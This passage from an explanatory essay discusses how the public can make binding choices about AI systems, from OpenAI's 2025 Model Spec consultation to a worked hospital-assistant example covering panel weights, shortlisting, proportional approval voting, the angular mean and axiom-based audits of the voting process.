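Critics of this kind of consultation think it gives companies legitimacy too easily. A company can choose the people, the questions and the method of measuring agreement, announce that it asked a thousand people and they mostly agreed with it, and then adopt the suggestions it likes. The American planner Sherry Arnstein made a similar complaint about city programmes in 1969, classing consultation without power as a form of tokenism. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news report, makes the milder point that basic values remain "largely determined by provider companies rather than public input".

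OpenAI's 2025 survey gives the critics some support. The change OpenAI adopted on political content was a clarification, while its staff rejected or postponed the two proposals where many participants wanted more permissive rules. OpenAI also wrote that the higher a rule stands in the Spec's hierarchy, the less likely the company is to change it. But the lower rules are mostly defaults that users can change themselves. A user who dislikes a chatbot's tone can ask for another, so tone doesn't need a vote. Users can't change the rules at the top, so a collective decision matters most there, but the public has the least influence over them.

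The developers have good reasons for caution. The participants judged one answer at a time, and people ranking four replies to a single user can't see what would happen if a chatbot wrote tailored political messages for millions. OpenAI's reviewers also had to consider whether a model could reliably work out a user's intentions and whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale manipulation. Given how persuasive AI already is, they were probably right to refuse. A company is also legally responsible for what its product does, while the people who voted for a harmful rule would face no consequences. Finally, a thousand people who can read English are not obviously entitled to set binding rules for more than a billion users.

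These are good reasons not to make that particular survey binding, but weaker reasons never to give the public a binding decision. If the participants didn't know about the dangers of political targeting, OpenAI could have given them the evidence and time to discuss it, as Meta did for its questions about chatbots. OpenAI itself says people need more context and time to deliberate, and that a process with many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy.

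A company could start with a single low-risk default, such as whether a chatbot gives its own opinion when asked a divisive political question. It would promise in advance to adopt whatever a properly informed sample of the public decided, unless the decision broke the law or a safety rule the company had already published. If the sample then chose something the company disliked and the company adopted it anyway, critics would have much less to complain about.

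## Running and auditing a collective choice for an ordinary AI system

A hospital can let the people its AI affects make a binding decision about it more easily than a company with a billion users can, because the hospital knows who those people are and can switch the AI off. Suppose a hospital wants one AI assistant for its patients, nurses, doctors and managers. The assistant would answer patients' questions, draft notes for nurses, summarise records for doctors, and decide each morning the order in which staff return patients' calls. Patients want to reach a person, nurses want fewer interruptions, doctors want accuracy and managers want to save money.

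### Finding the decisions

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann and colleagues go through the stages of making an AI system and match most of them to a problem that social choice theorists already study. For the hospital, this gives roughly the following list.

| Stage | A question for the hospital | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build it | Should an AI answer patients at all, and what must it prove first? | A yes-or-no vote, or a choice of several requirements |
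| Data | How much should it learn from doctors' notes, nurses' notes and patients' messages? | Dividing a whole into shares |
| Labels | Was this message urgent? | Combining judgements about a fact |
| Model and training | A more accurate model, or one that staff can understand? | Choosing one option |
| Fine-tuning | Which principles should it follow? | Choosing several options |
| Launch | Has it met the requirements? | A yes-or-no vote |
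| Daily use | Which guidelines and websites may it consult? | Dividing into shares, perhaps with vetoes |

The best method for combining people's judgments depends on the type of problem. If three annotators disagree about whether a message describes a heart attack, there is a right answer, and the hospital should give the most weight to the annotators who are usually right. If they disagree about whether a reply sounds cold, it may be better to record the full range of opinions. For a numerical requirement, such as the highest acceptable error rate, Bachmann and colleagues suggest the median, which limits the influence of extreme answers.

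The first stage is the easiest to skip because the hospital has often signed a contract before anyone consults the patients. The options should include not using AI, and perhaps hiring two more receptionists instead. Permission should cover only the use people voted on, so the hospital should ask again if it later wants the assistant to predict which patients will miss appointments.

Bachmann and colleagues warn that developers can easily use technical requirements as a reason to ignore the public. To guard against this, engineers could rule out the models that can't do the job and let the participants choose among the rest.

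### Stakeholders and weights

Suppose the hospital treats 20,000 patients a year and employs 900 nurses, 300 doctors and 50 managers. If everyone has one vote, patients have 94% of the votes and doctors have about 1%. If each group has a quarter of the votes, one manager counts as much as 400 patients. The hospital might instead set up a panel of 100 people with one vote each: 40 patients, 30 nurses, 20 doctors and 10 managers.

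Another hospital could reasonably choose different numbers. Bachmann and colleagues think the weights may need to differ between stages, and that people should also set them democratically, for instance through a council advised by experts. Doctors' votes could count for more on whether a message was urgent, and patients' votes on who may read their messages. The framework also excludes whoever controls the AI from the stakeholders, because that party can influence the result in other ways. Here the managers sign the contract and choose the settings, so there is good reason to give them few votes.

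The food-rescue project shows how a panel can fail to represent the people a system affects. Lee and colleagues recruited volunteers, mostly by email, and all but one were white. Of the 16 who answered a survey about themselves, 14 had a university degree. The researchers left out the people who ate the food, partly because the charity had no contact details for them. A hospital has its patients' contact details, so it can draw names by lot. It can also pay people for their time and ask relatives or advocates to speak for patients who are too ill to take part.

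Taking part may also change how people see the system. According to *The Right to AI* (2025), which reviews nine participatory projects, the food-rescue participants came to trust the algorithm more and understand it better. Greater trust is welcome, but the hospital shouldn't treat it as proof that the assistant works.

### Questions

The panel can't study every suggestion, so somebody has to make a shortlist. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, residents send in over 1,000 ideas each time the city lets them vote on part of its budget, and volunteers spend four months cutting these to about 20. Elkind, Han and Xia (2026) argue in *Shortlisting* that this step deserves as much care as the vote.

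One of their examples fits the hospital. Suppose the hospital can afford two new features for the assistant, and the four groups have equal weight. Patients most want A, nurses B, doctors C and managers D, but everyone's second choice is E. A shortlist of four that tries to represent every group will consist of A, B, C and D. Whichever two the hospital buys from that shortlist, two groups get nothing they wanted, although both would have been happy with E.

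Elkind and colleagues therefore suggest judging a shortlist by the final decision it leads to. The hospital could ask a few randomly chosen panel members to read the full list and check whether they would have chosen an option that is missing from the shortlist. It should also publish the options it cut. Leaving out a popular option can make its supporters feel manipulated, even if it would have lost.

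### Ballots and the voting rule

Approval ballots are probably the most practical kind for choosing several principles. Each person ticks every option they find acceptable, which takes much less effort than ranking 20 options. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2020) points out two drawbacks. A blank box may mean that the voter objects or that she doesn't care, and voters can't say that two options belong together or must never be combined.

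Suppose the panel can adopt three of these six rules for the assistant:

- **a:** Keep replies short.
- **b:** Send routine questions to the website.
- **c:** Never page staff at night about routine questions.
- **d:** Put patients through to a person whenever they ask.
- **e:** Explain test results in plain words.
- **f:** Reply in the patient's own language.

The 60 staff approve a, b and c, and the 40 patients approve d, e and f. If the hospital just counts approvals, a, b and c win by 60 to 40, and the patients get none of the options they approved.

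Proportional approval voting scores each possible set of winners. Each voter adds one point for the first winner they approve of, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. The set with the highest total wins.

| Rules adopted | Points from 60 staff | Points from 40 patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 60 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Two staff rules and one patient rule | 60 × (1 + 1/2) = 90 | 40 | 130 |
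| One staff rule and two patient rules | 60 | 40 × (1 + 1/2) = 60 | 120 |
| d, e and f | 0 | 40 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 73 | 73 |

The staff get two rules and the patients get one, because a third rule for the staff would add 20 points, while a first rule for the patients adds 40. The Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed this method in 1895, according to *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (2017).

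Thiele also suggested maximising the number of people who get at least one rule they approve, but this can give very small groups too much weight. Lackner and Skowron give an example with three places to fill, where 66 voters approve a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. Including everyone requires choosing d, e and one of a, b or c, so a single voter gets as many places as the 66. Proportional approval voting gives two places to the 66 and one to the 33.

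In the hospital, nine sets tie on 130 points, because any two staff rules can go with any one patient rule. Some of these sets would work badly. Rule c forbids paging staff at night about routine questions and rule d requires putting patients through whenever they ask, but the ballots don't show that the two conflict. The hospital needs a second vote, or at least somebody to check the winning sets for contradictions. It should also use the method only where different rules can coexist. If 40% of the panel approved something dangerous, a proportional method would probably adopt it.

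### Rules that overrule the same people every day

The assistant also puts patients' calls in order every morning, and it can't hold a vote each time. The staff and patients could agree on a scoring formula once, but averaging their scores can make the minority lose every dispute. Staff have 60% of the votes and patients have 40%. Suppose that, after urgent calls, the staff want to return quick calls first and the patients want to return complicated ones first. Each member of staff would give a quick call +1 point and each patient would give it −1, so the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. Only the order matters, so a bonus of 0.2 has the same effect as a bonus of 1, and quick calls come first every morning.

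Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied this kind of averaging, which other researchers had proposed for driverless cars that must choose whom to endanger. They treat each person's weights as an arrow and measure disagreement by the angle between arrows, from zero for two people who agree to 180 degrees for two who disagree about everything. Even when everyone is honest, a minority wins less than its proportional share of the disputes, and the fraction it wins shrinks as the disagreement grows. If groups exaggerate strategically, the result is either unstable or a complete victory for the majority.

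*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) presents a fixed formula that does better. Its "angular mean" minimises squared angles to people's arrows, whereas the ordinary average minimises squared straight-line distances. With two groups, it turns the arrow 40% of the way from the staff's direction to the patients'. The table shows how many disputes the patients would win.

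| Angle between the two groups' arrows | Ordinary average | Angular mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 37% | 40% |
| 150° | 26% | 40% |
| 170° | 11% | 40% |
| 180° (opposite) | 0% | 40% |

The angular mean is provably proportional for any number of groups. This means that, on average over time, a group with a given share of the people agrees with at least that share of the formula's decisions about which of two cases comes first. The proof assumes that cases vary equally in every direction, but the angular mean remained proportional in tests that relaxed this assumption.

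The guarantee is weak for any group that isn't a majority, because a random order would agree with that group half the time and so meet the same standard. The angular mean can also produce compromises that nobody asked for. When the staff and patients want opposite things, its arrow is 72° away from the staff's. If the only other feature is how long a patient has waited, the formula gives a weight of about 0.31 to quick calls and 0.95 to waiting time, even though neither group wanted waiting time to count. It could equally well put the patients who have waited longest last, because the two directions are mathematically equivalent.

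A simpler compromise would use the staff's order on three mornings out of five and the patients' order on the other two. The patients would again win 40% of the disputes, and everybody could understand why. This is fair over a month, but not to someone with a complicated problem who calls on a morning when the order in use ranks such problems lower. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed scoring formula can be proportional within every list either, although the shortfall shrinks as lists get longer. A method that lowers people's weight within a list each time they win a dispute can be proportional within every list, but it is harder to explain.

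The hospital should first check how much people disagree. In the original data on food donations, kidney transplants and driverless cars, the ordinary average and the angular mean were within about 1° of each other, so the choice between them hardly mattered. When the researchers kept only the two features that divided people most, the worst-treated person in the kidney data got 0.3 times their proportional share of agreement under the ordinary average, compared with 3.3 times under the angular mean.

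### Protected rights and a date of review

Some requirements should never be put to a vote. The assistant must keep patients' records confidential, respect a refusal of treatment, pass on signs of an emergency, and give nobody worse care because of race or disability. The law already requires much of this. The hospital should publish the list of requirements before the panel meets, so that managers can't add to it when they dislike a result. The list should also be short, because each item leaves the panel less to decide.

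The panel's decisions should expire after a year unless a new panel renews them. Most of next year's patients had no say this year, and the assistant may get worse as medicines and guidelines change. The decisions should be reviewed sooner if the supplier replaces the underlying model, the hospital wants a new use, or the assistant fails an audit. If nobody renews the decisions, staff can go back to answering the telephone themselves, which is a much safer fallback than any available to a society that depends on a superintelligence.

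### Audit tests

Theorists describe good voting rules by axioms, which are properties a rule should always have. Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting how often an AI system violates these axioms, since a complex system is unlikely to be perfect. An auditor can run four tests with little more than the ballots and a way to rerun the process.

| Test | What should happen | What a failure looks like |
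|---|---|---|
| Swap two people's ballots | Nothing changes if they have equal weight | A rule wins only when a particular doctor supports it |
| Add a duplicate option | The decision stays the same in substance | A second copy of one rule helps another rule win |
| Remove a participant | She does no better by staying away | Some patients get a result they like more by not voting |
| Raise support for the winner | It still wins | A rule loses because more people ranked it first |

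The swap test matters most when a language model summarises people's comments, because it might give more weight to the first comments it reads. Such a model may also give different answers to the same input, so auditors should first rerun it without changing anything. If the result changes in 3% of the plain reruns and 20% of the swaps, the swaps are affecting the result when they shouldn't. A system that ignores everybody would pass this test, so auditors should also compare the assistant's answers with those it gives without the panel's rules. If most panel members prefer the answers without the rules, the exercise has made things worse.

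Duplicates can cause trouble even for proportional approval voting. If someone adds "Be brief" to the ballot and the same 60 people approve it, then "Keep replies short", "Be brief" and one patient rule also score 130. If that set won, the staff would use both their places on one idea. Merging duplicates before the vote prevents this. A reward model needs its own test for duplicates. In the experiment by Procaccia and colleagues, descriptions of Paris about romance scored highest at first. After the researchers added near-copies of some answers, descriptions about art scored highest.

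Instant runoff can fail the last two tests in a single election. Suppose the panel ranks three policies for night-time calls:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | A | B | C |
| 30 | B | C | A |
| 37 | C | B | A |

B has the fewest first places, so it is eliminated, and C beats A by 67 to 33. If four of the 33 people in the top row don't vote, A is eliminated instead, and B beats C by 59 to 37. Those four prefer B to C, so they get a worse result by voting. If they vote but move C to the top of their ballots, A is again eliminated and B beats C by 59 to 41, so C loses because four more people ranked it first. Removing only one of the four would not have revealed the problem, so auditors should also remove groups of people who voted alike. Ranked pairs chooses B in all three cases.

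Proportional approval voting passes the removal test except when there are ties. Suppose a patient's vote changes the winning set from X to Y. Without her vote, X scored at least as high as Y, so Y can win only if she gives it more points than X, which means she approves more of the rules in Y than in X. If the hospital's software fails this test when there is no tie, it probably has a bug.

Training a model to prefer one answer to another can lower the preferred answer's own score. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) found this in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* when they trained six of Meta's Llama language models on pairs of answers. For instance, the preferred answer's score might fall from 2.0 to 1.8 while the rejected answer's falls from 1.5 to 1.0. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, a small amount of extra support can't shrink the gap between the two scores. Auditors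 should check both that gap and how often the assistant gives the preferred answer, because nurses who voted for "call the ward" won't be satisfied if the assistant now says it less often.

Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, distinguish testing a rule from testing one of its results. Nobody may be able to improve on the panel's last decision, even if the same rule would choose badly with different ballots. Auditors should therefore check the real decision and run the rule on thousands of invented ballots. An and Du describe neural networks that copied a voting rule's results accurately but broke its principles in unfamiliar cases. The invented ballots should create rare situations such as near-ties and cycles, because ordinary elections may never trigger such faults.

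The hospital also has to decide how many failures it will tolerate. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) recommends measuring the degree to which a voting rule satisfies each axiom. The Borda count violates independence in theory, but it scored consistently well on stability in Scottish local elections and artificial data. A rare failure over the length of replies may not matter, but even one breach of confidentiality should trigger a review. The hospital should set these limits before it sees the results.

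For decisions that repeat, auditors need a record of who won each dispute. If patients have 40% of the weight, they should win about 80 of 200 disputes over the order of calls. If the disputes are independent, between 66 and 94 wins could easily be due to chance, but 30 could not.

### Which precautions carry over

Many of the precautions for a superintelligence are useful in a hospital, but not all of them are worth the trouble.

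| Precaution | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| Fix the electorate and the rule before anyone sees the votes | Unchanged |
| Publish how the shortlist was made, and merge duplicates | Unchanged |
| Keep basic rights outside the vote | Unchanged |
| Use a separate AI to brief the voters | Unchanged |
| Make stopping the AI easier than starting it | Unchanged |
| Require near-unanimity or several vetoes | Matters less, except for irreversible actions |
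| Avoid leaving anything to chance | Matters less, and drawing lots is a fair way to break a tie |
| Prevent every profitable lie on a ballot | Matters less, since the panel votes again next year |
| Give future people a proxy | Matters less, since next year's patients can join the next panel |
| Stop voters from copying themselves | Does not apply |
| Work out what people would want after much more thought | Does not apply, since the hospital can inform people and ask them |

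The first group of precautions guards against people who might manipulate the procedure, and a manager protecting a budget has reasons to do that too. The second group mostly guards against irreversible mistakes. If the panel chooses an irritating tone for the assistant, the hospital can change it the same week, so requiring 90% support would be silly.

But changing the formula the next day won't help a patient whose message about chest pain went to the bottom of the list. So the hospital should keep a veto over the few actions that could cause serious injury. For example, a doctor or nurse should approve any change to a patient's medicine, however the panel votes.

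The hospital can also lose the ability to go back to its old system. Once it has dismissed its receptionists and nobody remembers how to sort calls by hand, switching the assistant off may be more dangerous than leaving a faulty one running. The hospital should keep enough trained staff to run the old telephone line, and have them run it for a day every few months.
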